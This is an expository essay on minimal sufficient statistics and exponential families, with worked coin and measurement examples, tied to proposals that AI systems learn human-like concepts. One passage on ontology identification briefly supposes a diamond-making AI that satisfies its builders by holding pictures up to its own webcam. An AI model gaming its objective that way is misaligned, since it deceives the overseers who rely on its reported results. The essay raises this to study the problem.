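# Minimal sufficient statistics as a model for the concepts an AI should learn

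## Concepts as summaries of data: the terms needed

A sealed box of gas holds an enormous number of particles, each with its own position and speed. Suppose a physicist recorded all of these for one small region near the left wall and wanted to use the record to predict the state of a region near the right wall. Almost all of the record would be useless, because collisions scramble the details long before they reach the far side. The useful part is the average energy of the particles, which in a simple gas amounts to the temperature. Once the physicist knows that, the full record improves the prediction by almost nothing.

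The example holds only if the gas is close to equilibrium and the two regions are far apart, since neighbouring regions push on each other directly. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a forum post that works through the case, adds that if a piston can compress the gas, or gas can flow in and out, the pressure is needed as well as the temperature. A small region also gives only an estimate of the temperature. *Estimate of temperature and its uncertainty in small systems* (2011) treats such a system as a thermometer whose reading has an error.

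A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of data that keeps all the information the data carry about a chosen target, and a *minimal* sufficient statistic is the smallest such summary. Mandelbrot (1962), in *The Role of Sufficiency and of Estimation in Thermodynamics*, related sufficiency to the physical idea of thermal equilibrium.

Since 2020, several researchers have proposed that concepts work like temperature. On this view, the concept "tree" or "dog" is a summary that keeps what helps to predict other things and drops the rest. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a research plan posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes a strong version of the idea, in which the information about a system that matters far away from it fits into a fairly small summary, people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds would learn roughly the same ones. If this is right,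 a capable AI should learn concepts that people can recognise and could use to specify what they want from it.

Under the proposal, a concept should meet three requirements, and it can easily meet one while failing another. The summary should be *predictive*, meaning that it keeps the information in the data about the target. The complete record of the particles meets this requirement trivially. The summary should also be *short*, a requirement that even a blank page meets. Finally, it should be *shared*, meaning that agents who learned separately end up with the same summary, or at least ones that translate into each other.

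That last requirement does not obviously follow from the other two. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice and Bob watch the same stream of numbers and predict it equally well, so they would offer the same odds on any bet. Alice models the numbers as rolls of a single biased die, while Bob uses a complicated neural network in which nothing is labeled "bias". One reader of the LessWrong plan suggested separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that good small summaries exist, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is only one natural set of them. Much of the evidence for the first hypothesis does not support the second.

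### Two coins in a bag

One example illustrates most of the definitions. A bag holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it three times.

A *random variable* is a quantity that takes each of its possible values with some probability. For example, the result of the first toss is a random variable, and before anyone knows which coin is in play, the probability of heads is 0.5. A *parameter*, usually written θ, is a number that picks out one probability distribution from a set of candidates. Here θ is the coin's bias, meaning its probability of heads, which is either 0.8 or 0.2. The *model family* is the set of candidates, which contains every distribution that an agent treats as possible for the data. Someone who had never looked into the bag might use a much larger family that includes every bias from 0 to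 1. The family is an assumption the agent makes, and much of what follows depends on it.

A *statistic* is any function of the data. If the data are a sequence of coin tosses, the number of heads is a statistic, and so are the first toss and the full sequence. A function that returns seven for every sequence is also a statistic, though a useless one.

Two variables are *independent* if learning one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. The tosses in this example are not independent. If the first toss lands heads, the coin is probably the one that favours heads, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises from 0.5 to 0.68. But if the gambler already knows which coin it is, the first toss doesn't change the probabilities for the second. With the 80% coin, the second toss has a 0.8 chance of heads however the first one lands. The tosses are *conditionally independent* given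 the bias.

The identity of the coin is also a *latent variable*, an unobserved variable included in a model to explain what is observed. The gambler sees only the tosses. In a model of the world, nearly every concept is a latent variable, even an everyday one like a ball. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* argues that the eye receives a mass of visual data, from which the brain constructs "this ball", and that "balls in general" is even further from anything a person could observe, because it is a collection of rough facts, such as that balls are mostly round and tend to bounce.

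### Measuring information

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For a random variable X with probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a toss of a coin that lands on one side 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess. Entropy falls quickly as the bias grows. *A Didactic Journey from Statistical Physics to Thermodynamics* (2024) compares three tosses of a fair coin, which have 3 bits of entropy, with three tosses of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, which have 0.86 bits in total. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) explains that entropy is approximately the smallest average number of bits needed to transmit the outcome, which makes it a natural measure of how short a summary is.

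*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another, on average. Before any toss, the gambler's uncertainty about which coin it is amounts to 1 bit. After one toss, 0.72 bits remain, so that the toss carries 0.28 bits of information about the coin. In symbols,

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

which is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

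*Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares two probability distributions for the same variable. If outcomes really follow P and an agent expects Q, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

is the agent's average penalty, in bits, for having the wrong expectations. An agent who believes that the 80% coin is fair pays 0.28 bits per toss. The divergence is not symmetric: an agent who takes a fair coin for the 80% coin pays 0.32. Mutual information is itself a divergence, between the true joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. This makes it possible to put a number on "almost independent", and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, measure the errors in their own conditions this way.

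### Sufficient and minimal

Write D for the data, θ for the target and T(D) for a summary. The summary is *sufficient* for θ if, once one knows T(D), the data are independent of θ:

P(D | T(D), θ) = P(D | T(D)).

In words, once the summary is known, the rest of the data adds no information about the target. *Algorithmic Statistics* (Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, 2000) states the same condition in terms of information, I(θ;D) = I(θ;T(D)), and requires it to hold for every prior over the model family. Without that requirement, a summary that ignored the data could count as sufficient, because an agent already certain which coin it had would learn nothing about the coin from any data.

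For coin tosses, the number of heads is sufficient for the bias θ. A particular sequence of n tosses with s heads has probability θˢ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. There are "n choose s" such sequences, so the probability of getting s heads in any order is that number times θˢ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability of the sequence given s heads, and θ cancels. For example, given two heads in three tosses, HHT, HTH and THH each have probability one third for both the 80% coin and the 20% coin, so the order of the heads doesn't help tell the coins apart.

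Whether the count of heads is enough depends on the model family, which is the range of explanations the gambler takes seriously. Suppose the bag might also contain a coin that tends to repeat its last result. That coin is more likely to produce HHT than HTH, although both have two heads, so the count is no longer enough.

A *minimal sufficient statistic* is a sufficient statistic that can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. In ordinary cases one exists, and any two of them carry the same information. For the two coins, the number of heads is a minimal sufficient statistic. If each coin is equally likely at the start, three heads make the 80% coin 64 times as likely as the other, and two heads make it 4 times as likely. One head makes the other coin 4 times as likely, and no heads make it 64 times as likely. Each count gives different odds, so a summary that merged two counts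 would lose information about which coin was flipped. The table compares the number of heads with some alternatives, under the same starting assumption.

| Summary of three tosses | Length (entropy, in bits) | Information about the bias (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 2.76 | 0.59 |
| Number of heads, plus the first toss | 2.44 | 0.59 |
| Number of heads | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| Which side came up more often | 1.00 | 0.52 |
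| First toss alone | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The summaries in the top three rows are all sufficient, but only the number of heads is minimal. Recording only which side won, as in the fourth row, halves the length of the summary and loses 0.07 bits. An agent with limited memory might well prefer this summary, but exact sufficiency rules out any loss, however small. That is a fairly serious weakness in exact sufficiency as a model of the concepts that real minds use.

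### Sufficient for what?

"Sufficient" always means sufficient for some target, and writing about concepts often runs three kinds of target together.

In classical statistics, the target is a model's parameter, such as the bias of the coin. In *Public Static: What Is Abstraction?*, an early statement of the proposal about concepts, the target is a future or distant observation. A function f(X) is a good summary of X if P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y that is far enough away. For Wentworth and Lorell, the target is a latent variable inside an agent's model. The gas example includes all of these, which may be why it is popular and why it can mislead. The average energy of the left-hand region is a statistic, and the state of the right-hand region is a distant observation. Temperature is a parameter in the physicist's equations, or a latent variable in the mind of anyone who thinks about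 hot and cold things. In this case they correspond so closely that it hardly matters which one a writer means.

The smallest summary of data for predicting an observation can be smaller than the smallest summary for estimating a parameter. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. One head in two tosses and fifty heads in a hundred both give a probability of one half that the next toss will be heads, so an agent that only has to predict that toss can treat them as the same data. An agent estimating the bias has to distinguish them, because a hundred tosses place the bias close to one half while two tosses leave it very uncertain. Predicting the next hundred tosses together also requires this distinction. How much smaller the predictive summary can be therefore depends on which observations the agent expects to need to predict.

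Latent variables are harder to separate from parameters, because once a parameter has a prior, a single agent's calculations often come out the same for both. But a statistician states the model family openly, so everyone who discusses θ is discussing the same thing, whereas a latent variable belongs to somebody's private model. "Sufficient for the bias of the die" is a clear condition to Alice, but it is much less clear what it means for Bob's network. Latent variables also differ from statistics, since a statistic is by definition a function of the data and a latent variable usually isn't. For example, three tosses never settle for certain which coin came out of the bag, though a thousand tosses leave very little doubt. Evidence that a concept is a sufficient statistic therefore does not automatically support the claim that it is a latent variable, or vice versa.

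### Ontology identification

An agent's *ontology* is the set of variables in which it describes the world, and *ontology identification* is the problem of finding what in one agent's model corresponds to a concept in another's. The usual example is an AI that should produce diamonds. People can define diamond precisely, as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the AI uses a program that predicts very accurately what its webcam will show next. Its builders can compare the predictions with what the webcam shows, but, as *Ontology Identification* argues, they have no general method for getting from the program's internal workings to the number of diamonds in the world, even if the program contains an atomically detailed model of the world. No variable in the program is labeled "diamond", and the relevant facts may be scattered across many variables. Christiano, Cotra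 and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a person who keeps track of where the diamond is and an AI that instead keeps track of what is at each point in space. Asking the AI for pictures of diamonds would not solve the problem, since it could hold pictures up to its own webcam. The requirement that concepts be shared is therefore important. If every good predictor must contain something from which one could compute "diamond", the builders at least know that there is something to look for, whereas there may not be if equally good predictors can describe the world in variables that do not translate into one another.

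## 1920 to 1957: the smallest summary that loses nothing

Sufficiency entered statistics through a practical question about measurement error. Astronomers who measured the same thing many times needed to know how widely the results scattered, and they usually used one of two formulas. One takes the average distance of the measurements from their mean. The other squares the distances, averages the squares and takes the square root. If the first is multiplied by a suitable constant, both estimate the standard deviation σ of a normal distribution (the bell curve). The astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended the first formula in a 1914 book, while admitting that most textbooks advised the opposite. *Fisher in 1921* (Stigler, 2005) describes how the statistician Ronald Fisher looked into the claim in 1919 and published the result in 1920.

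The textbooks were right, because in large samples the unsquared formula needs about 14% more measurements to match the accuracy of the squared one. Fisher then worked out the exact behaviour of the two estimates for samples of four. He found that once the squared estimate is known, the distribution of the unsquared one no longer depends on σ, so computing it as well adds no information about σ. However, someone who starts from the unsquared estimate can still improve on it by computing the squared one.

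The reason is geometric. Subtracting the mean from each of the four measurements gives the coordinates of a point. The squared formula gives this point's distance from the origin, up to a constant factor. Under a normal distribution, all possible points at a given distance are equally likely, whatever σ is. The point's direction therefore carries no information about σ, and direction is all that any other formula could add once the distance is known.

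Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, named this property sufficiency and made it central to a general account of statistics. Fisher described the purpose of statistical methods as "the reduction of data", which means replacing numbers too many to take in with a few that keep as much of the relevant information as possible. Fisher stated that what counts as relevant depends on choosing beforehand the mathematical form of the population, which amounts to choosing the model family, and deciding which of its parameters matter. For example, in tables of recovery from smallpox among vaccinated and unvaccinated patients, one school of statisticians treated the proportion of vaccinated patients as relevant and others did not, so they reduced the same data differently.

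### The factorization theorem

Fisher's definition was hard to apply because it compares a statistic with every other statistic one could compute from the same data. The *factorization theorem* lets statisticians check the formula for the probabilities instead. Statisticians usually credit the theorem to Fisher and to Jerzy Neyman, who published a version in 1935. Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage proved a very general form in 1949.

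Write P_θ(x) for the probability of data x when the parameter is θ. A statistic T is sufficient for θ exactly when the probabilities split into two factors,

P_θ(x) = g_θ(T(x)) · h(x),

where the factor h does not involve θ, and the factor g involves the data only through T(x).

When the data can take only separate values, such as sequences of coin flips, the proof is short. Suppose first that T is sufficient. The probability of x is the probability of getting the summary T(x), times the probability of x given that summary. By the definition of sufficiency, the second of these does not depend on θ, so it can serve as h, and the first can serve as g. Now suppose instead that the probabilities split in this way. The probability of getting a particular summary t is g_θ(t) times the sum of h over all the data sets with that summary. Dividing the probability of x by this total cancels g_θ(t) and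 leaves

P_θ(x | T = t) = h(x) / Σ h(x′),

where the sum runs over the data sets x′ with T(x′) = t. No θ remains, so T is sufficient.

### Sorting data into classes

The theorem identifies sufficient statistics but does not pick out the smallest. Lehmann and Scheffé (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, asked which sufficient statistic reduces a problem as far as possible, and gave a way to construct it. Put two data sets x and y in the same class exactly when the ratio P_θ(x)/P_θ(y) does not depend on θ. In other words, there is a positive number k, the same for every θ, such that

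P_θ(x) = k · P_θ(y).

(This second form still makes sense if some values of θ make both probabilities zero. Data sets that are impossible under every θ can be left out.) The class a data set belongs to is then a minimal sufficient statistic.

The class is sufficient because, if we fix one representative of each class, the probability of any x is the probability of its representative times a factor that does not depend on θ, which is the form the factorization theorem requires. The class is also minimal. If S is any other sufficient statistic and S(x) = S(y), then by factorization the probabilities of x and y are g_θ(S(x)) · h(x) and g_θ(S(y)) · h(y). The g factors cancel, so the ratio is h(x)/h(y), which does not involve θ, and x and y belong to the same class. The value of any sufficient statistic therefore determines the class.

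With the data x held fixed, P_θ(x) is a function of θ called the *likelihood function*. Two data sets are in the same class exactly when their likelihood functions differ at most by a constant factor. The likelihood function up to scale therefore labels each class, which makes it a minimal sufficient statistic.

Stigler argues that Fisher's work on sufficiency was partly an answer to Karl Pearson, the editor of *Biometrika*, who had asked in 1916 for the logic behind estimating a parameter by the value that makes the data most probable, which is where the likelihood function peaks. In a summary of November 1921, Fisher declared that estimates of this kind are always sufficient, but Stigler reports that by 1925 he had learned otherwise. The location of the peak may leave out information about the parameter that the whole function always keeps. In one of Lehmann and Scheffé's examples, measurements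 are equally likely to fall anywhere between θ − ½ and θ + ½, and the minimal summary is a pair of numbers, the smallest measurement and the largest. If they are 0.9 apart, θ must lie in an interval of length 0.1, but if they are only 0.1 apart, the interval has length 0.9. A single estimate of θ would not show how long the interval is.

A minimal summary can be much longer than the parameter it is about. The Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with far more extreme values than the normal. Fisher pointed out that the mean of 100 observations from it locates the centre no better than a single observation does. The minimal summary is the full list of observations sorted by size, which drops only the order in which they arrived. Later theorems explained why minimal summaries are usually this long.

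### The posterior as a label

An agent who starts with a prior over θ can use its *posterior*, meaning its probabilities for θ after seeing the data, as the label instead. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ | x) = P(θ) P_θ(x) / Σ P(θ′) P_θ′(x).

If two datasets have proportional likelihood functions, the constant cancels and the posteriors are the same. Conversely, if the posteriors are the same, dividing each by the prior leaves proportional likelihood functions. This division requires a prior that gives every θ in the family some probability. (For a continuous parameter, it is enough that the prior density is positive everywhere and the likelihood changes smoothly with θ.) Under these conditions, the map from data to posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic. John Wentworth later took this fact as a starting point for a theory of concepts.

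The choice of prior doesn't affect the classes. Fisher objected strongly to priors because he considered them arbitrary. For example, an agent who treats every value of a probability p as equally likely will get a different posterior from one who defines an angle θ by sin θ = 2p − 1 and treats every angle as equally likely. This is a problem for estimating p. But both posteriors depend on a series of trials only through the numbers of successes and failures, so the two agents sort the data into the same classes.

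### What two agents must then agree on

Suppose two agents have the same data, target and model family, and each finds a minimal sufficient statistic. Each statistic is a function of the other, because each is minimal and the other is sufficient. The two statistics therefore sort the data into the same classes and differ only in the labels they give those classes. With coin flips, one agent might record the number of heads, and the other the fraction of heads or a curve of posterior probabilities.

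This is classical statistics' strongest support for the hope that separate minds would share their concepts. The agents can have different priors, learning methods and internal codes. They can even describe the family differently, since the classes depend only on which distributions it contains.

The result guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anybody can find it. An agent that stored the number of heads in encrypted form would also have a minimal summary, but people without the key could do very little with it. The result also does not cover agents who, like Alice and Bob, offer the same odds without sharing a model family. For example, an agent might follow the rule of assigning heads a probability of (s+1)/(n+2) after seeing s heads in n flips of a coin. An agent who started out treating every bias as equally likely would make the same bets. But the rule describes a single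 distribution over sequences, and a family with one member has no distributions to tell apart, so every sequence falls into one class. The rule-following agent still has to keep s and n, but it uses them to bet on the next flip rather than to distinguish between members of a family.

### Four coin flips

Sharing a model family is also a demanding condition. For example, two agents watch the same four coin flips. The first assumes that the flips are independent, with an unknown bias. The second assumes a *first-order Markov chain*, in which the chance of heads on each flip may depend on the previous flip. The Markov family has three unknown numbers: the chance a that the first flip is heads, the chance p of heads after heads, and the chance q of heads after tails.

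For the first agent, as in the earlier example of the two coins, only the number of heads matters, and the 16 possible sequences fall into 5 classes. The second agent calculates a sequence's probability by multiplying one factor for the first flip by one factor for each step from a flip to the next. HHTH has probability a · p · (1−p) · q, and HTHH has probability a · (1−p) · q · p. These probabilities are equal, so the two sequences share a class. HHHT has probability a · p · p · (1−p), whose ratio to the other two changes with p and q, so it belongs to a different class. In general, two sequences share a class for the second agent only if they have the same first flip and the same number of each kind of step (heads to heads, heads to tails, tails to heads, tails to tails). That gives 14 classes, which the table separates with semicolons.

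| Number of heads | Independent flips: one class per row | Markov chain: classes within the row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | HHHH | HHHH |
| 3 | HHHT, HHTH, HTHH, THHH | HHHT; HHTH and HTHH; THHH |
| 2 | HHTT, HTHT, HTTH, THHT, THTH, TTHH | HHTT; HTHT; HTTH; THHT; THTH; TTHH |
| 1 | HTTT, THTT, TTHT, TTTH | HTTT; THTT and TTHT; TTTH |
| 0 | TTTT | TTTT |

Both agents reason correctly from the same data, but the second agent's summary keeps nearly the whole record. If all 16 sequences are equally likely, the full sequence has an entropy of 4 bits, the second agent's summary 3.75 bits and the first agent's 2.03 bits. The second agent's summary compresses the data more when there are more flips. For 100 flips, it groups the roughly 10³⁰ possible sequences into 9,902 classes, while the first agent's summary groups them into 101.

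The second agent can work out the number of heads from its own summary, but the first agent cannot recover the steps from the number of heads. This is because independent flips are a special case of the Markov chain, in which a, p and q are all equal. Lehmann and Scheffé note that a statistic sufficient for a family is also sufficient for any part of that family. So when one agent's family contains another's, the agent with the larger family can always compute the other's minimal summary.

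Suppose a third agent also uses a Markov chain, but is certain that the first flip is fair. The first flip then matters only through the step that follows it, so two more pairs of classes merge, leaving 12. One of these contains HTTH, THTT and TTHT, which do not all have the same number of heads. The third agent's minimal summary therefore does not determine the first agent's, nor does the first agent's determine the third's. Neither family contains the other, because the third agent has ruled out a coin whose bias also affects its first flip.

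The number of classes also does not depend on how much the agents disagree. If the second agent thought that p and q could differ from a by at most 0.001, it would still need all 14 classes, because the ratios would still vary slightly. In practice, such an agent nearly agrees with the first. Statisticians later handled such cases by allowing a summary to lose a little information.

### When the smallest summary does not exist

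The proofs above cover discrete data. For continuous data, such as exact positions, any single data set usually has probability zero, so the comparison has to use probability densities. *Sufficiency and Statistical Decision Functions* (Bahadur, 1954) developed the general theory. According to *On the Existence of a Minimal Sufficient Subfield* (Hasegawa and Perlman, 1973), Bahadur's methods produce a minimal summary whenever the family is *dominated*, meaning that every distribution in it has a density with respect to the same measure. For most textbook families, that measure is ordinary length, area or volume.

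Without that condition, a minimal summary may not exist. In 1957, T. S. Pitcher published a family for which no sufficient summary is a function of every other sufficient summary. In general theory, statisticians often replace the summary with the collection of events it determines, called a *subfield*. Landers and Rogge showed with two counterexamples in 1972 that a minimal statistic and a minimal subfield need not exist together. *Properties of Conditional Expectation Operators and Sufficient Subfields* (2010) includes an example of two sufficient subfields whose combination is not sufficient, even though it contains all the information in each.

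Landers (1974), in *Minimal Sufficient Statistics for Families of Product Measures*, considered data made up of separate components, each with its own model family. Under fairly mild conditions, the whole has a minimal sufficient statistic exactly when every component has one, and it consists of the components' statistics placed side by side.

More often, a minimal summary exists but a standard test picks out the wrong one. This can happen because changing a density at isolated points doesn't change any probability. Hasegawa and Perlman give a simple example with three distributions, uniform on the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. All that matters about an observation is which interval it fell in. But the density ratio of the first two distributions can take any value between 2 and 3, where neither has any probability. If we fill in those values with a sloping line, and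 do the same for the other pairs, Pitcher's 1965 construction gives every point its own label, and the "minimal" summary becomes the exact observation.

Cavalcante and Patriota (2026), in *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, showed that the ratio test, as many textbooks state it, is false for continuous data. Their counterexample uses two or more measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known spread. For each θ, they set the density to zero at a single point, choosing the points so that every possible data set has zero density for some θ. This doesn't change any of the distributions, because a single point has probability zero. But for any two different data sets, there is a θ at which one density is zero and the other is not. The ratio of their densities is therefore never constant, and by the textbook test the full list of measurements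 would be minimal, even though their sum is sufficient. The usual proof wrongly assumes that the factorization holds at every point, but it holds only outside a set of probability zero.

Comparing densities only at a countable set of parameter values, such as the rational numbers, fixes the problem. Changing each density on a set of probability zero then cannot affect the result, because countably many such sets still have total probability zero. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it takes the same value on any two data sets whose densities are proportional across all those parameter values. Lehmann and Scheffé warned of a "pathological" choice of densities in 1950 and restricted their own construction to a countable subset, but later textbooks often left out this precaution.

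The failures of existence could not matter to an agent with finite data. A camera, a thermometer or a computer file can only be in one of finitely many states, and for such data the short proofs given earlier hold however large the model family is. But a faulty test can still mislead. The other counterexample from Cavalcante and Patriota has just four outcomes, with probabilities θ/3, 2θ/3, (1−θ)/3 and 2(1−θ)/3. The second outcome is always twice as likely as the first, and the fourth twice as likely as the third, so the minimal summary records only which pair the outcome came from. A criterion published by the statistician Johann Pfanzagl in 1994 would allow the wrong conclusion that all four outcomes must stay separate, because it checks whether the probabilities differ without allowing for a constant factor. The ratio test correctly groups the outcomes into the two pairs.

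For finite data, the smallest exact summary always exists, but it may be as large as the data. If an agent watching the four flips treats every probability distribution over the 16 sequences as possible, no two sequences have proportional likelihoods, so each sequence forms its own class and the minimal sufficient statistic is the complete record.

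## 1934 to 1974: why short exact summaries need exponential families

The minimal summary of n coin flips is a single count of heads, however large n is, while the minimal summary of n observations from a Cauchy distribution is a list of n numbers. Four authors in four countries worked out what separates the two cases between 1934 and 1936.

An agent with limited memory can keep a fixed-length summary by updating it after each observation and then forgetting the observation. If the summary instead grows with the data, the agent has to store more and more or lose information.

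### Totals that never get longer

In an *exponential family*, the probability (or density) of a single observation x has the form

p_θ(x) = exp[ a(x) + b(θ) + w₁(θ)f₁(x) + … + w_k(θ)f_k(x) ].

Each f depends only on the observation, each w depends only on the parameter, and the number k of products is fixed. A coin flip fits this form with k = 1. If x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and θ is the probability of heads, the log-probability is x · log(θ/(1−θ)) + log(1−θ).

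Probabilities of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add. For n observations, the part of the log-likelihood that involves both the data and θ is

w₁(θ) Σf₁(xᵢ) + … + w_k(θ) Σf_k(xᵢ).

By the factorization theorem, the k totals Σf₁(xᵢ), …, Σf_k(xᵢ) are sufficient for any n. Cavalcante and Patriota prove that they are also minimal, as long as no weighted combination of the w's has the same value for every θ. If such a combination exists, one can rewrite the family with fewer products.

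For example, the probability that a gas in equilibrium is in a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/cT), where T is the temperature and c is a constant. Here f is the energy and w is −1/cT, so estimating the temperature from a record of the particles' states requires only their total energy. According to *Sufficient Statistics*, a set of annotated reading notes, Mandelbrot's 1962 paper argued in the other direction, deriving the exponential formula from the requirement that a summary of finite dimension be sufficient.

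Whether a family is exponential depends more on which distributions it contains than on the shape of each one. Suppose an agent is sure that its data come from a Cauchy distribution centred at either 2 or 6. Then one running total, the sum of log[p₂(x)/p₆(x)] over the observations, is sufficient. Similarly, an agent with m candidate distributions needs at most m − 1 totals if they all allow the same observations. For Cauchy data, the summary must grow with the number of observations only if the centre could be anywhere in a continuous range.

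### The theorem of Darmois, Koopman and Pitman

Fisher came close to the theorem in 1934. *Exponentielle Familien, Suffizienz und das Theorem von Darmois-Koopman-Pitman* (Führer, 2019), a thesis that compares the original papers, shows that he derived the exponential form for a single parameter but attached no special importance to it. Georges Darmois stated the general result to the French Academy of Sciences on 8 April 1935, in a report of less than two pages without a proof. Three weeks earlier, the American Mathematical Society had received Koopman's manuscript, which contained a careful proof and was published as *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic* (Koopman, 1936). Edwin Pitman published a third, more informal version in December 1936.

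The theorem has three main conditions: the observations are independent draws from the same distribution p_θ, the range of possible values is the same for every θ, and the densities and the summary are smooth enough to rule out certain tricks. Under these conditions, if k numbers are sufficient for a sample of more than k observations, the family is exponential, with at most k products.

Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, points out that a single sample size is enough for this conclusion. If an agent can always reduce three observations to two numbers without loss, the family must be exponential, so the agent can also reduce a million observations to two numbers.

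The main idea of the proof fits into a few lines when the summary T is a single number and there are two observations. Choose a reference value θ₀ and write

ℓ_θ(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x).

Because T is sufficient, the sum ℓ_θ(x₁) + ℓ_θ(x₂) depends on the data only through T, for every θ. Now shift x₁ by a tiny amount δ₁ and x₂ by a tiny amount δ₂, chosen so that T stays the same. The sum must stay the same too, so

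ℓ′_θ(x₁)δ₁ + ℓ′_θ(x₂)δ₂ = 0,

where the prime marks the slope in x. The same shift must also leave the sum unchanged for any other parameter value, such as θ₁. Comparing the two equations gives

ℓ′_θ(x₁) / ℓ′_θ₁(x₁) = ℓ′_θ(x₂) / ℓ′_θ₁(x₂),

wherever these slopes are not zero. The left side involves only x₁ and the right side only x₂, yet they are equal for all pairs of observations. Both must therefore equal a number that does not depend on the data at all, which we can call w(θ). So ℓ′_θ(x) = w(θ)ℓ′_θ₁(x), and integrating over x gives

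log p_θ(x) = log p_θ₀(x) + w(θ)ℓ_θ₁(x) + b(θ).

This is an exponential family with one product, in which f is the function ℓ_θ₁.

If the summary has k numbers and there are more than k observations, some shift of the observations always leaves all k numbers unchanged. The same kind of comparison then allows at most k independent functions f. Koopman made this argument with determinants and wrote out the case of two parameters and three observations.

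Independence splits the log-likelihood into one term per observation. A fixed range keeps the logarithms finite for every θ, and smoothness makes the tiny shifts possible. Koopman assumed that the densities are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near each point, but he required the summary only to be continuous. Identical distributions matter less. Führer reports that Edward Barankin and Ashok Maitra extended the theorem in 1963 to independent observations with different distributions.

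### Four models of a measurement

Suppose someone takes 1,000 measurements and wants to keep all the information they contain about the unknown parameters. How much data they need to keep depends on the model.

| Model of each measurement | Smallest exact summary | Numbers to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, unknown centre and spread | Sum and sum of squares | 2 |
| Uniform between 0 and an unknown θ | Largest measurement | 1 |
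| Cauchy, unknown centre | All measurements, sorted | 1,000 |
| 99% from a normal, 1% from a wider normal with the same unknown centre | All measurements, sorted | 1,000 |

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-density contains the products (μ/σ²) · x and (−1/2σ²) · x², so the summary consists of the totals Σx and Σx². If σ is known, the second coefficient is constant and Σx is enough. If σ is unknown but known to equal μ, there is only one unknown parameter, but the summary still needs both totals because both coefficients vary and neither is a linear function of the other.

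The uniform distribution from 0 to θ has a one-number summary although it is not an exponential family. The density of n measurements is 1/θⁿ if the largest is below θ and zero otherwise, so only the largest matters. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a range that does not move with θ. A measurement of 5 rules out every θ below 5, whereas in an exponential family no single observation can rule out one parameter value without ruling out all the others. Pitman studied such moving ranges in the 1936 paper. If only the lower end moves and the density otherwise has an exponential form with one product, the summary is the smallest measurement and one total.

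For the Cauchy distribution, the likelihood of a centre θ is proportional to 1 divided by

(1 + (x₁−θ)²) · (1 + (x₂−θ)²) · … · (1 + (xₙ−θ)²).

This product is a polynomial in θ, and its roots are the complex numbers x₁ ± √−1, x₂ ± √−1 and so on. Anyone who knows the likelihood curve can find the roots and read off every measurement.

The last model in the table, which the statistician John Tukey made well known, is nearly normal. Suppose the main normal has a standard deviation of 1 and the wider one has 10. Most batches of 20 measurements would contain no draw from the wider one. But the density is a sum of two exponentials, and the logarithm of that sum does not break up into a fixed number of products, so the smallest exact summary grows from one number, the sum of the measurements, to the whole list. This would happen even if only one draw in a billion came from the wider normal.

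Under Tukey's model or a Cauchy model, the sum and the sum of squares are not always enough to tell which centre the data favour. The measurements 2, 3 and 7 have the sum 12 and the sum of squares 62, and so do 1, 5 and 6. Under a normal model with a standard deviation of 1, each set is as likely with a centre of 2 as with a centre of 6. Under Tukey's model, the first set favours 2 over 6 by about 59 to 1, because the 2 and the 3 are close together and the 7 could well be a stray reading. The second set favours 6 by the same odds. A Cauchy model with a scale of 1 gives odds of 6.5 to 1 in the same directions.

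### How one number can hold two

In pure mathematics, a single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers. Dudley gives the example of interleaving decimal digits. Interleaving x = 0.1234 and y = 0.9876 gives z = 0.19283746, from which one can recover both x and y (apart from ambiguities such as 0.0999… = 0.1000…). The same method would pack a thousand Cauchy measurements into a single number, and that number would be sufficient. More generally, there is a one-to-one measurable map, with a measurable inverse, between spaces of any two dimensions. The "dimension" of a sufficient statistic is therefore meaningful only if one restricts the allowed summaries.

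Packing saves no memory, because two numbers with ten digits each become one number with twenty digits. The smoothness conditions exclude maps of this kind, which makes the count of numbers a reasonable stand-in for the length of the summary. Interleaving is not smooth. For example, if y is 0.5, then z jumps from about 0.459 to 0.55 as x reaches 0.5.

Requiring the summary to be continuous removes the jumps but only partly solves the problem. Dudley cites J. L. Denny's 1964 result that, for a space of any dimension, some continuous functions to single numbers are one-to-one except on a set of measure zero. Dudley's version of the theorem needs only a continuous summary because it requires the factorization to hold at every point, including the exceptional ones.

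The theorem needs a range without gaps because a gap can also let one number carry the information of two. In another of Dudley's examples, each observation lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. The family has two parameters, one for the chance of landing in the upper interval and one for the shape of the density within each interval. An exact summary would normally need two totals, the sum of the observations and the count in the upper interval. But with two observations, the sum determines the count. If the sum is below 2, both observations are in the lower interval. If it is between 2 and 4, there is one in each, and if it is above 4, both are in the upper interval.

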